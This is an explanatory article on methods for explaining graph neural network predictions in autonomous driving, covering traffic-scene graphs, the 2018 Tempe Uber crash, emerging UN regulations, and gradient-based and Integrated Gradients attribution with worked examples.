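# Explaining the Decisions of Graph Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Settings such as Autonomous Driving

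## What is a graph neural network, and how does it represent a traffic scene?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input, meaning a set of objects and the connections between them. Like other neural networks, it calculates its outputs using adjustable constants called weights, which are tuned on known examples until the outputs are right. What distinguishes a GNN is that it passes information along the connections of the graph. Researchers use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, recommend products and model transport networks. In autonomous driving, an important use is trajectory prediction, which means forecasting where a road user will move in the next few seconds so that the automated car can plan its own path.

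A trained GNN outputs a forecast without an explanation, and its weights are too numerous and interdependent for an engineer to infer one from them. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which identify the part of the input (a pedestrian, a stretch of lane, the speed of the car ahead) that accounts for an output. What these methods can find depends on how a GNN passes information through the graph.

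### Message passing

A graph consists of objects, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which a graph has a set of n nodes, an n × n table (the adjacency matrix) with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. A car's features might be its position and speed. The neighbours of node i, written N(i), are the nodes that share an edge with it.

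A GNN updates every node in rounds, called layers. Writing h_i for the numbers that node i holds at the start of a round, one round of message passing consists of three steps:

m_ij = ψ(h_i, h_j), for every neighbour j in N(i)

m_i = ⊕ m_ij, taken over all j in N(i)

h_i′ = φ(h_i, m_i)

The function ψ builds a message from each neighbour, the operator ⊕ combines the messages into one, and φ merges the result with the node's previous state. Both ψ and φ are small neural networks, each with its own weights. The operator ⊕ is a sum, a mean or a maximum, because the order in which a computer lists the neighbours is arbitrary and must not affect the result.

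After one layer a node holds information about its neighbours, after two layers about its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. This limits which parts of the graph can explain an output. If a model has two layers and reads its output from a single node, nothing three edges away can have contributed to that output, even if it looks relevant to a person.

Three common layers differ mainly in how much weight they give to each message. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes the plain sum:

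h_i′ = MLP((1 + ε)·h_i + Σ h_j)

The sum runs over the node's neighbours, MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and ε adjusts how much the node's own features count. A sum depends on the number of neighbours, so two identical pedestrians contribute twice as much as one, whereas a mean would be the same in both cases.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each message down by the degrees of the two nodes, a node's degree being the number of its edges:

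h_i′ = σ(W · Σ h_j / √(d_i·d_j))

In this formula, W is a table of weights and σ is a simple non-linear function. The sum includes node i itself, so every degree counts one extra edge from the node to itself. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes the GCN as taking a mean, which is close enough for most purposes. For a car of degree 8, the sum gives a pedestrian of degree 2 a weight of 1/√16, or a quarter, and a busy lane segment of degree 32 a weight of 1/√256, or a sixteenth. The layer therefore discounts well-connected neighbours even before training.

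In the graph attention network (GAT) the weights of the messages depend on the features of the nodes, through a function that training adjusts. In the form that Joshi uses, the weight of neighbour j is

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ exp(q_i · k_j′), with the sum over all j′ in N(i)

where q_i and k_j are the features of the two nodes after multiplication by learned weight tables. The larger the product q_i · k_j, the larger the share of the total that neighbour j receives. All shares are positive and add up to 1. They look like a ready-made explanation, although whether they are one is disputed.

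The choice of layer also affects what happens when someone deletes a neighbour to see whether it mattered. In a GIN, the deletion removes one term from the sum and leaves the other messages unchanged. In a GAT, the remaining weights must still add up to 1, so if three neighbours had a third each, the remaining two now have half each. In a GCN, the deletion changes the node degrees, which changes the weights. Deleting a car is therefore a slightly different test in each of the three, and in a GAT or GCN it also changes how much the other neighbours count.

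### From the street to the graph

Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023), in *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations*, built a predictor called XHGP (Explainable Heterogeneous Graph-based Policy). It represents a traffic scene as a heterogeneous graph, which has several types of nodes and edges. The model uses two seconds of recorded movement and a detailed map to forecast the next six seconds of movement for one vehicle, the focal agent. The graph covers the area up to 80 m ahead of this vehicle, 20 m behind it and 50 m to the sides.

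The graph has three types of node, for vehicles, pedestrians and pieces of lane, and five types of edge. A vehicle or pedestrian node holds a short history of position, speed, acceleration and rate of turning, with a flag for which of the two it is. A lane node is a 20 m piece of a lane's centre line, stored as a row of points. Each point has a position, a direction and four yes-or-no marks for a stop line, a turn stop, a crosswalk and a traffic light. A small recurrent network (a network that reads a sequence one step at a time) condenses each history or row of points into a single list of numbers, which is the node's starting value for message passing.

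| Edge type | What it joins | When it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | Lane to lane | One segment follows the other along the lane |
| Proximal | Lane to lane | The segments lie close together and point in similar directions |
| Vehicle-to-lane | Vehicle to lane | Within 10 m; the focal agent connects to every lane in the area |
| Vehicle-to-vehicle | Vehicle to vehicle | Less than 20 m apart |
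| Pedestrian-to-vehicle | Pedestrian to vehicle | Less than 20 m apart |

XHGP then applies two layers, each with two attention steps. The layer first weights a node's neighbours within each edge type, much as a GAT does. It then weights the edge types against each other, since lanes may matter more than pedestrians for some nodes and less for others.

These thresholds matter because an explanation can include only what the graph contains. A car at 50 km/h covers 20 m in about a second and a half. A pedestrian standing 25 m ahead of the car has no edge to it, so information about that pedestrian can reach the forecast only through another nearby vehicle. XHGP also has no edges between pedestrians. If a child runs into the road after a parent, an explanation drawn from these edges cannot show that the child is following the parent, and this limit comes from the graph's design rather than from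 anything the model learned.

Other methods construct the graph differently. *ROADSCENE2VEC* (Malawade, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool that derives graphs from camera images or from a driving simulator. The edges represent relations such as distance and direction, with thresholds that the user sets. The simulator data also include the state of each vehicle's lights, which XHGP's vehicle nodes lack.

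### Why a graph rather than a picture

Earlier predictors drew the scene as an image from above, with lanes, crossings and vehicles in separate colour channels, and gave it to a convolutional network, the standard type of network for images. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mode-as-Sequence* that drawing the scene onto a grid introduces rounding errors and that processing the grid takes a lot of computation. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues add that image networks have difficulty with interactions over long distances, and that an image may lose which lane leads into which. For example, two lanes that run side by side for fifty metres and then lead to different roads appear in the image as neighbouring strips of pixels, whereas the graph's successor edges record where each lane leads.

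A graph can also represent any number of road users in the same format. Its main advantage for explanation is that its nodes and edges stand for things people talk about, such as road users and the relations between them. An importance score for an edge can refer directly to a pedestrian and a car, whereas someone reading a pixel's score must first work out what the pixel belongs to.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that methods which fade parts of an image in and out do not carry over cleanly to graphs, because an edge is either present or absent. A half-present edge is a kind of input that was not in the model's training data. They also note that the structure several nodes form together can matter more than any single node, and scoring nodes one at a time will miss this.

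### Transformers and the state of the benchmarks

Many current trajectory predictors are called transformers rather than GNNs, but the two are closely related. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every element of the input computes an attention weight for every other element. Joshi compares the equations side by side and shows that the transformer's attention formula is the GAT formula with the sum taken over all elements instead of only the neighbours. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states as a theorem that a standard transformer encoder layer performs one step of message passing on the complete graph, in which every node has an edge to every other. Joshi attributes the success of transformers partly to hardware, since graphics processors multiply large, full tables much faster than they collect messages along scattered edges.

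The evidence on which architectures lead in 2026 is somewhat patchy. Waymo runs one of the main public benchmarks, and according to its *Challenges* page it is holding no formal competition this year, though its leaderboards remain open. According to Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page, the interaction task in the 2025 round was to forecast the next eight seconds of movement for two interacting road users from one second of recorded movement. Zhou and colleagues report that they won it. Their model relies mainly on an existing scene encoder, QCNet, which applies attention among map elements, between road users and the map, and among road users. They describe the leading recent methods as mostly transformers. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) also names transformer-based models as the state of the art on the Waymo data and on nuScenes, the dataset used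 for XHGP.

On Argoverse 2, another large benchmark, the figures come from the papers' own tables. The main score is the error in metres at the end of the best of six predicted paths, plus a penalty if the model gave that path a low probability. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compares single models, not ensembles, and gives 1.79 for DONUT, 1.84 for DeMo and 1.91 for QCNet. HeteroGCN, a graph convolutional model, has 1.90, so the older family is behind the leaders but level with QCNet, a well-regarded attention model. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) puts its own model level with DeMo at the top, even though DONUT's figure in *MoCAR* is better than DeMo's. This discrepancy shows how much such rankings depend on which rival models a paper includes.

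Not all of these predictors are fully connected. In Xu and colleagues' model, attention runs along edges that link a road user to nearby lanes and other nearby road users, and each edge carries the distance, the bearing and the difference in heading. These edges effectively form a traffic graph, although it is not called one. The model rebuilds this graph after predicting each piece of the path, so an edge that matters for the second piece may no longer exist for the fifth.

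Most of what researchers have learned about explaining GNNs therefore also applies to these predictors, but their graphs can be too large for a person to inspect edge by edge. A fully connected graph of 100 scene elements has 9,900 directed edges. For graphs this large, it makes more sense to ask how much each road user matters rather than each edge, as Jost and colleagues do when they remove surrounding agents from the input and measure the effect.

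### A car with two reasons to brake

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, is useful for seeing what explanation methods do. A focal car receives three messages: 1 from a pedestrian p, 1 from a stopped vehicle v, and 0 from a parked car k. Each edge has a gate a, a number that multiplies the message and equals 1 when the edge is intact and 0 when someone has cut it. From the messages the model computes a score

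s = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a_p + a_v + 0·a_k))

where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The car brakes when s is at least 0.5. In effect the model adds up the messages, as a GIN would, and caps the total at 1.

| Edges cut | Sum of messages | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Brake |
| k | 2 | 1 | Brake |
| p | 1 | 1 | Brake |
| v | 1 | 1 | Brake |
| p and v | 0 | 0 | Do not brake |

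Either the pedestrian or the stopped vehicle alone is enough to make the car brake. Cutting just one of their edges leaves the score unchanged, so by that test p and v look as irrelevant as the parked car. The decision changes only when both edges are cut. This situation can arise in real traffic, since a driver who comes up behind a stopped car at an occupied crossing also has two sufficient reasons to brake.

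### What counts as an explanation, and of what

Suppose a method explains the braking by pointing to the parked car. A driving instructor might well accept this, because children run out from behind parked cars. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it matches what a person would consider the reason. But it is not faithful, meaning that it does not match what the model computes, since k's message is 0 whatever the state of its gate. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "It braked for the stopped vehicle" sounds odd when there is a pedestrian in the road, yet v's message is enough by itself to produce the decision. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues ask for explanations that identify features important "to the model, not (only) to the human". Approval from human judges cannot establish faithfulness, because they judge an explanation by the traffic scene without seeing what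 the model computes.

A second distinction concerns where the explanation comes from. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure computes for a model that is already trained and stays unchanged. A self-explaining model outputs an explanation together with its prediction. In the usual design, as Kakkad and colleagues describe it, one module picks a part of the graph and another module predicts from that part alone, and the two train together. (The vocabulary in this area is not settled. Yuan and colleagues call a model "interpretable" if it supplies its own account and "explainable" if it remains a black box that needs post-hoc methods, while others use the two words interchangeably.)

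Explanations also differ in scope. Most methods explain one prediction, such as that the car braked in this scene because of p or v. Yuan and colleagues call these methods instance-level and distinguish them from model-level methods, which describe a model's behaviour in general. In the braking example, a model-level explanation would be the rule that the car brakes whenever the messages add up to at least 0.5. Such a rule is much harder to write down for a real predictor. In 2020 Yuan and colleagues knew of only one model-level method for GNNs, XGNN, which generates artificial graphs that the model assigns to a given class with high confidence. They warn that these graphs may not resemble anything in the real world. For example, a graph generated for a traffic model could represent a junction that no one would build.

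## Why do engineers need the reasons behind a model's action?

People want explanations of a driving model for at least four purposes: to find its faults before release, to argue that it is safe, to investigate a crash, and to tell passengers or other road users what the car is doing. An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

Engineers looking for faults before release want to find cases where the model is right for the wrong reason. For example, a model may correctly predict that a car will stop at a crossing, but base this on a van that is parked there in most of the recordings. The test error stays low as long as the van is there. Only a faithful explanation exposes the fault, since a merely plausible one would point to a pedestrian instead. Speed matters little because the computation can run overnight, but the method has to handle thousands of scenes and produce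 results that someone can sort, since this kind of fault shows up as a pattern across many scenes.

A safety argument has to cover situations that nobody has tested. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) notes that scenario tests can give assurance for common situations but are harder to use for rare ones, where data are scarce. Manufacturers may also tune a system to the scenarios they know it will face. An explanation could help if it showed, for example, that the model's forecast for a pedestrian depends on her position and speed and hardly at all on whether there is a crosswalk. An accurate explanation of one braking decision would not establish this general claim about the model, and a thousand consistent explanations would establish it only for similar scenes.

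A crash investigator needs to know why a specific version of the software produced a specific output. She can compute a post-hoc explanation months later if the car stored the model's inputs and the manufacturer kept the exact weights. The manufacturer has an interest in the result, so someone else should be able to repeat the calculation.

Passengers need a short message within a second or two, while people outside the car may need an account they can follow after an accident. ITU (2021), the UN agency for telecommunications, asks what the public would expect a driverless car to have recorded if it hit a child when nobody was watching. A display can produce the message "Stopping for a pedestrian" by naming the nearest pedestrian, but this explanation is plausible without being faithful if the model never used that pedestrian. The International Transport Forum takes its definition of explainability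 from an ISO standard, which requires a system both to express the important factors behind its results and to do so in a way that humans can understand.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

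| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
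| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian and did not predict that she would cross. The NTSB could trace the wrong forecasts to a design rule. After labelling an object, the software gave it a goal typical of its kind. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's previously detected positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. As a result, while the woman was walking across the road, the software alternately treated her as standing still and as travelling down the next lane.

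The wrong forecasts used up time the car needed to stop. The software limited ordinary braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³. From 20 m/s (45 mph), a car within those limits takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and travels about 26 m in that time. It then needs another 16 m to stop, for a total of 42 m. Based on the logged speeds, the car was still roughly 48 m away 2.5 seconds before impact. A correct forecast at that moment would have been just early enough for a full stop, ignoring delays in the computer and the brakes.

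The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking hard. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

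The car therefore failed to brake for several reasons: the label, the discarded history, the one-second delay and the braking limits. An explanation of the trajectory predictor alone would have covered only some of them. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It also criticised the company for switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

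The log does not show why the label kept changing. According to the NTSB, the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. But the same report says the software could predict a path for people away from crosswalks if it continually labelled them as pedestrians, so it must have been able to use that label there. Her location also does not explain why the label switched between vehicle, other and bicycle. The merged outline of a person and a bicycle could have confused the classifier, and so could her position in a traffic lane. The scheme that ranked the sensors against each other might also have contributed. Each possible cause would need a different repair: more recordings of people pushing bicycles, a classifier that relies less on location, or a new way of combining sensors. An investigator with the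 stored sensor data and the original classifier could have tried to distinguish between these causes, for instance by deleting the bicycle from the data and running the classifier again.

She would have needed Uber's cooperation. The NTSB's timeline relied on data and a playback that Uber supplied. The working group listed in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* included the NTSB's investigator, an Uber executive and a Volvo adviser.

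After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told the NTSB the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This was the company's own claim about an accident it already knew in detail. It does not show how the new version would have handled other cases, such as someone pushing a wheelchair or a shopping trolley.

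The NTSB says that Uber's path predictor used goals and tracking histories, and does not describe it as a GNN. The rule that discarded the history was part of the design, so Uber's engineers could have found it by reading the software. A GNN can make much the same error without such a rule. In a graph like that of XHGP, the predictor described earlier, vehicles have edges to nearby lanes and pedestrians do not. A pedestrian mislabeled as a vehicle would gain lane edges, and a model that forecast every road user on such a graph might then predict that she would follow the lane, because objects with lane edges usually did so in the training data. Crash investigators could not find the cause of that error by reading the software, because it would lie in the model's weights.

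### What the rules require

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving systems, with largely the same technical content but different legal force. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan, and is binding on those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to turn into national law.

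Both centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. UN News (2026) reports that these procedures are subject to audit and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety-relevant events.

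The rules contain few numerical thresholds for driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes the provision that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative similarly said in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations.

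Published accounts of the rules describe records of behaviour but do not mention a duty to explain that behaviour from the model's internal workings. The NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, lists six groups of provisions in the draft: general driving requirements, interaction with users, duties of the manufacturer, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release. Gardner (2026), a lawyer who summarised the technical regulation after its adoption, calls its approach technology-neutral. A summary can omit a clause, so these accounts do not settle the exact wording. Still, a general duty to explain a neural network's outputs would be surprising in rules that do not require a neural network.

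The need for reasons can arise indirectly. A manufacturer that must investigate an incident and update its list of hazards from the findings will struggle if it cannot say why the model failed. The rules also require a data recorder for safety-relevant information. According to Sidley, the draft calls for standard formats and for interpretive information from the manufacturer. With that information, an investigator might learn what a field in the record means without learning why the model put a particular value there.

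How much an investigator could reconstruct depends on what the recorder keeps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal from May to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe that window would have covered everything since the first radar contact. But rerunning a graph-based predictor also requires the map, the tracked positions and speeds, and the version of the model that was in the car. The UN working group plans at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 according to GlobalAutoRegs, so these requirements may still change.

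The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which similarly cover safety management, assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and reporting of data from use. The EU AI Act of 2024 mostly leaves vehicles to this body of law. Its requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency and human oversight, do not apply to cars directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Two industry documents cover the engineering in more detail. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address and leaves the choice of technology open. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers the argument and evidence for the safety of AI components. A manufacturer could include explanations in its evidence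 under either document.

The International Transport Forum's recommendations appear to go further than the UN rules. It recommends that AI systems be able to show how specific inputs led to specific decisions, and that public authorities guarantee "a sufficient level of explainability". Its reason, that this ensures identified risks do not resurface, is too strong. An explanation may identify a cause, but engineers still have to fix the problem and run further tests to show that the risk has gone.

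### Power grids and drug toxicity

GNNs also suit systems outside transport that are already networks. In a power grid, the nodes are substations, generators and consumers, and the edges are power lines. Grid operators need to know whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line. Solving the physical equations for every possible failure takes time, but a trained GNN can estimate the results much faster.

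If the model classifies a dangerous grid state as safe, the loss of one line can push its current onto others, which overload and switch off in turn, possibly causing a blackout. The opposite error costs money because the operator starts expensive generators unnecessarily. An explanation that identifies the lines behind the model's classification lets the operator check them with the slower physical calculation. Without one, she may discover a wrong answer but cannot tell which other grid states would produce the same error.

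In drug development, the graph is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Chemists use GNNs to screen candidate drugs for toxicity before paying for laboratory work. A toxic compound that the model passes may reach animal tests or even human volunteers before anyone notices. If the model wrongly rejects a harmless compound, nobody makes it, so the error may never be discovered and a useful medicine may be lost.

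An explanation for a toxicity prediction typically highlights a group of atoms. A chemist can test it by making a variant without that group. If the variant is just as toxic, either the explanation was wrong or the model had learned something that only correlates with toxicity in its training data, such as the general type of molecule that one laboratory happened to study. Chemists and grid operators have an independent way to check an explanation and enough time to use it. Because a car with 2.5 seconds to stop has no such check or time, engineers have to examine its model's explanations before the drive or after a crash.

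### Is measured performance enough?

There is a serious case that engineers don't need explanations. According to a UK Government policy paper, the present system licenses human drivers as competent and then holds them accountable for what they do. It does so without inspecting their brains. An automated car that crashes less often than people do is safer even if nobody understands it, and doctors prescribe some useful drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood. Explanations can also do harm, because an engineer who believes a convincing but unfaithful one may stop looking for the real cause. The Tempe crash partly supports this view. Plain logs were enough to find the discarded history, and an attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death without anyone explaining the classifier.

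The argument is sound for common events, but testing for rare ones can take too many miles to be practical. If crashes of some kind occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about exp(−r·n). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so n must be at least ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American figure. To show that it does better, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take a thousand cars six years at 50,000 miles each per year. The software would change many times over that period, and strictly speaking each new version has its own crash rate. For crashes that occur once per million miles, the same fleet would need about three million miles, or three weeks of driving.

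Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows how little a history without fatal crashes can prove. The NTSB found that the company's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. By the same formula, 50,000 trips without a fatal crash show only that the risk is below about 1 in 17,000 per trip, and even this assumes that the software and the conditions stayed the same. Across all of Uber's test locations there had been 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. These figures did not reveal that the software discarded an object's tracking history each time its label changed, and a reader could easily have concluded from them that other people's driving was the main problem.

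An average can also hide who bears the risk. A fleet might halve deaths among car occupants while raising deaths among people who push bicycles across dark roads, and its overall record would still look good. The International Transport Forum says that simple comparisons between automated and human-driven vehicles raise practical problems for certification, and wants regulators to compare like with like and examine how risks shift within the population. Better statistics can partly answer this objection, but finer categories each contain fewer miles, so the problem with rare events returns.

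Explanations can help engineers decide what to test. If an explanation suggests that a predictor relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians, engineers can stage or simulate hundreds of crossings away from crosswalks within days, rather than wait for them to occur in traffic. The evidence then comes from the test results, with the explanation serving only as the reason for running the tests. A wrong explanation used this way wastes some tests. It becomes dangerous when a company cites it in a safety case as proof that the model ignores something, because the company may then never run the tests that could have contradicted it. Only experiments with engineers can show whether they find more faults with explanations than without them.

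## Can gradients and attention weights show what mattered?

The explanations of a GNN that need the least computation use gradients or attention weights. A gradient measures how much an output changes when one number in the network changes slightly. Software already calculates gradients during training, and it can calculate them for the inputs in the same way. An attention layer computes a weight for every message whenever the model runs. Both methods give each node or edge a score, called its saliency, and take little more computation than running the model, so an engineer could easily score thousands of recorded scenes. But it is hard to know whether a high score marks something that mattered to the output.

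### Plain gradients

An intact edge from neighbour j to node i has weight ω_ij = 1. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define its gradient score as

g_ij = ∂y/∂ω_ij, calculated at ω_ij = 1

where y is the output. The score is the rate at which y would change if the message on that edge began to fade. A trajectory predictor outputs whole paths, so the engineer first has to choose a single number as y, for example the focal agent's sideways position after three seconds. A pedestrian may affect how far a car gets without affecting which lane it takes, and her score will depend on that choice.

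Gradients can also be computed for node features. Yuan and colleagues describe a method that squares these gradients, which hides whether a feature counted for or against the output. Another method, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the layers, which discards evidence against the output.

Yuan and colleagues object that a gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from importance. For example, a model might forecast the distance in metres that a car will cover in three seconds as 3·v − 20·b, where v is its speed in m/s and b is 1 if its brake lights are on and 0 if they are off. At 15 m/s with the lights off, the forecast is 45 m, all of it due to speed. Yet the gradient is larger in magnitude for the brake lights (−20) than for speed (3). Multiplying each gradient by its input correctly attributes 45 m to speed and 0 m to the brake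 lights in this case.

That remedy fails under saturation, when small changes to the inputs no longer change the output. In the braking example, the score s = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a_p + a_v + 0·a_k)) cannot rise above 1. With all edges intact, the messages add up to 2, so a small change to any gate leaves s at 1. The gradient is therefore zero for the pedestrian and the stopped vehicle, which are both reasons to brake, just as it is for the irrelevant parked car.

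A milder form of saturation comes from converting scores into probabilities. For a two-way decision with probability P, the conversion multiplies every gradient by P·(1 − P), which is about 0.001 when P is 0.999. Engineers can avoid this by explaining the score instead of the probability. That does not help in the braking example, because the cap is part of the model itself.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

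Grad-CAM, a method developed for image networks, combines gradients with the numbers that nodes hold after the last layer. Writing h_nc for the c-th number held by node n, and N for the number of nodes, it calculates

w_c = (1/N) · Σ_n ∂y/∂h_nc

score_n = ReLU(Σ_c w_c · h_nc)

The weight w_c measures how strongly the output responds, on average, to the c-th number. A node scores highly if it has large values where the weights are large. An older method, CAM, takes the weights directly from the model's final layer, but it only works for models that average all their nodes just before that layer.

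Grad-CAM suits outputs about a whole graph, such as whether a traffic scene is risky. Yuan and colleagues note that it cannot explain an output that belongs to one node. If a model reads its forecast from the focal agent's node alone, it doesn't use the other nodes' last-layer values, but the Grad-CAM formula would still score them. Even for whole scenes, the scores can highlight the wrong node. After two rounds of message passing, a lane node holds information about nearby road users, so a lane's high score may be due to a pedestrian.

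Relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. In an ordinary layer, where unit j adds up its inputs x_i multiplied by weights w_ij, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / Σ_k x_k·w_kj) · R_j

Each unit passes its relevance R_j back to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. GNN-LRP applies this to graphs and scores whole walks through the graph instead of single edges. If every node held one number, a walk's score under the basic rule would be the starting node's input multiplied by the gradient of each step.

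Scoring walks is useful in traffic graphs because information travels through intermediate nodes. In XHGP's graph, for example, a vehicle links a distant pedestrian to the focal agent. A score on the last edge, from that vehicle to the focal agent, combines the effect of the vehicle's own behavior with the effect of the pedestrian information relayed through it, whereas GNN-LRP scores the two separately. However, the number of walks grows quickly with the number of layers. If each node receives ten messages per layer, 100 walks reach the focal agent in two layers and 10,000 in four.

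He and Mishne found a way to identify the highest-scoring walk without listing every walk. They tested it on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them "infected", with a four-layer GNN that predicts how many steps separate a node from the nearest infection. The correct explanation is the shortest path from that infection. Their method recovered 99.07% of these paths, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximate search, and both took about eight seconds on average. However, they included only nodes with a single shortest path, so the test doesn't cover cases with more than one correct explanation.

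Relevance propagation has the same weakness as the gradient in those cases. In the braking example, the ReLU unit outputs 0 when all edges are intact, so it receives no relevance to pass back. The basic rule assigns the whole score of 1 to the constant 1 in the formula and none to any road user.

### Integrated Gradients

The gradient is zero at the full graph, but it was not zero when there were fewer reasons to brake. Integrated Gradients makes use of this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, usually an empty input, to the actual input. For an edge e with gate a_e and baseline value a_e′, the score is

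IG_e = (a_e − a_e′) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂a_e dτ, with the gradient taken at a′ + τ·(a − a′)

If the baseline is the empty graph of the braking example, all gates open together as τ goes from 0 to 1:

| τ (how far each gate is open) | Sum of messages | Score s | Gradient for p and for v | Gradient for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
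| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient for the pedestrian is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so her attribution is 0.5. The stopped vehicle also gets 0.5, and the parked car gets 0. These attributions add up to 1, which is exactly how much the model's score rises from the empty graph to the full graph. This property is called completeness.

Completeness does not determine which baseline to use. If the baseline keeps the pedestrian and removes only the stopped vehicle, the sum of messages is at least 1 along the whole path, and the vehicle gets 0. That score correctly measures what the vehicle added to a scene that already had a pedestrian in it, but this is a different question. The choice is more awkward with node features. In coordinates centred on the focal car, setting all features to zero makes every road user stationary at the car's own position. The path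 from there to the real scene also runs through impossible positions, which are as foreign to the training data as half-present edges.

In practice, software evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. With five points in the braking example, at τ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient is 1 at two of them, so p and v get 0.4 each and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. More points reduce this error, but each requires another model run and gradient calculation.

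Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, removed the error by changing the model. Aumann–Shapley attribution, the integral above, extends the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit, to continuous quantities. They replaced the ReLU in a GIN with the polynomial z + θ·z², where θ is learned in training, and replaced any other operation that would stop the output from being a polynomial. Each block can at most double the polynomial's degree, so after L blocks the output has degree at most 2^L and its gradient along the path has degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical rule, integrates such a gradient exactly from its values at 2^(L−1) well-chosen points. Their four-block network needed eight points, and the remaining error was at the level of computer rounding.

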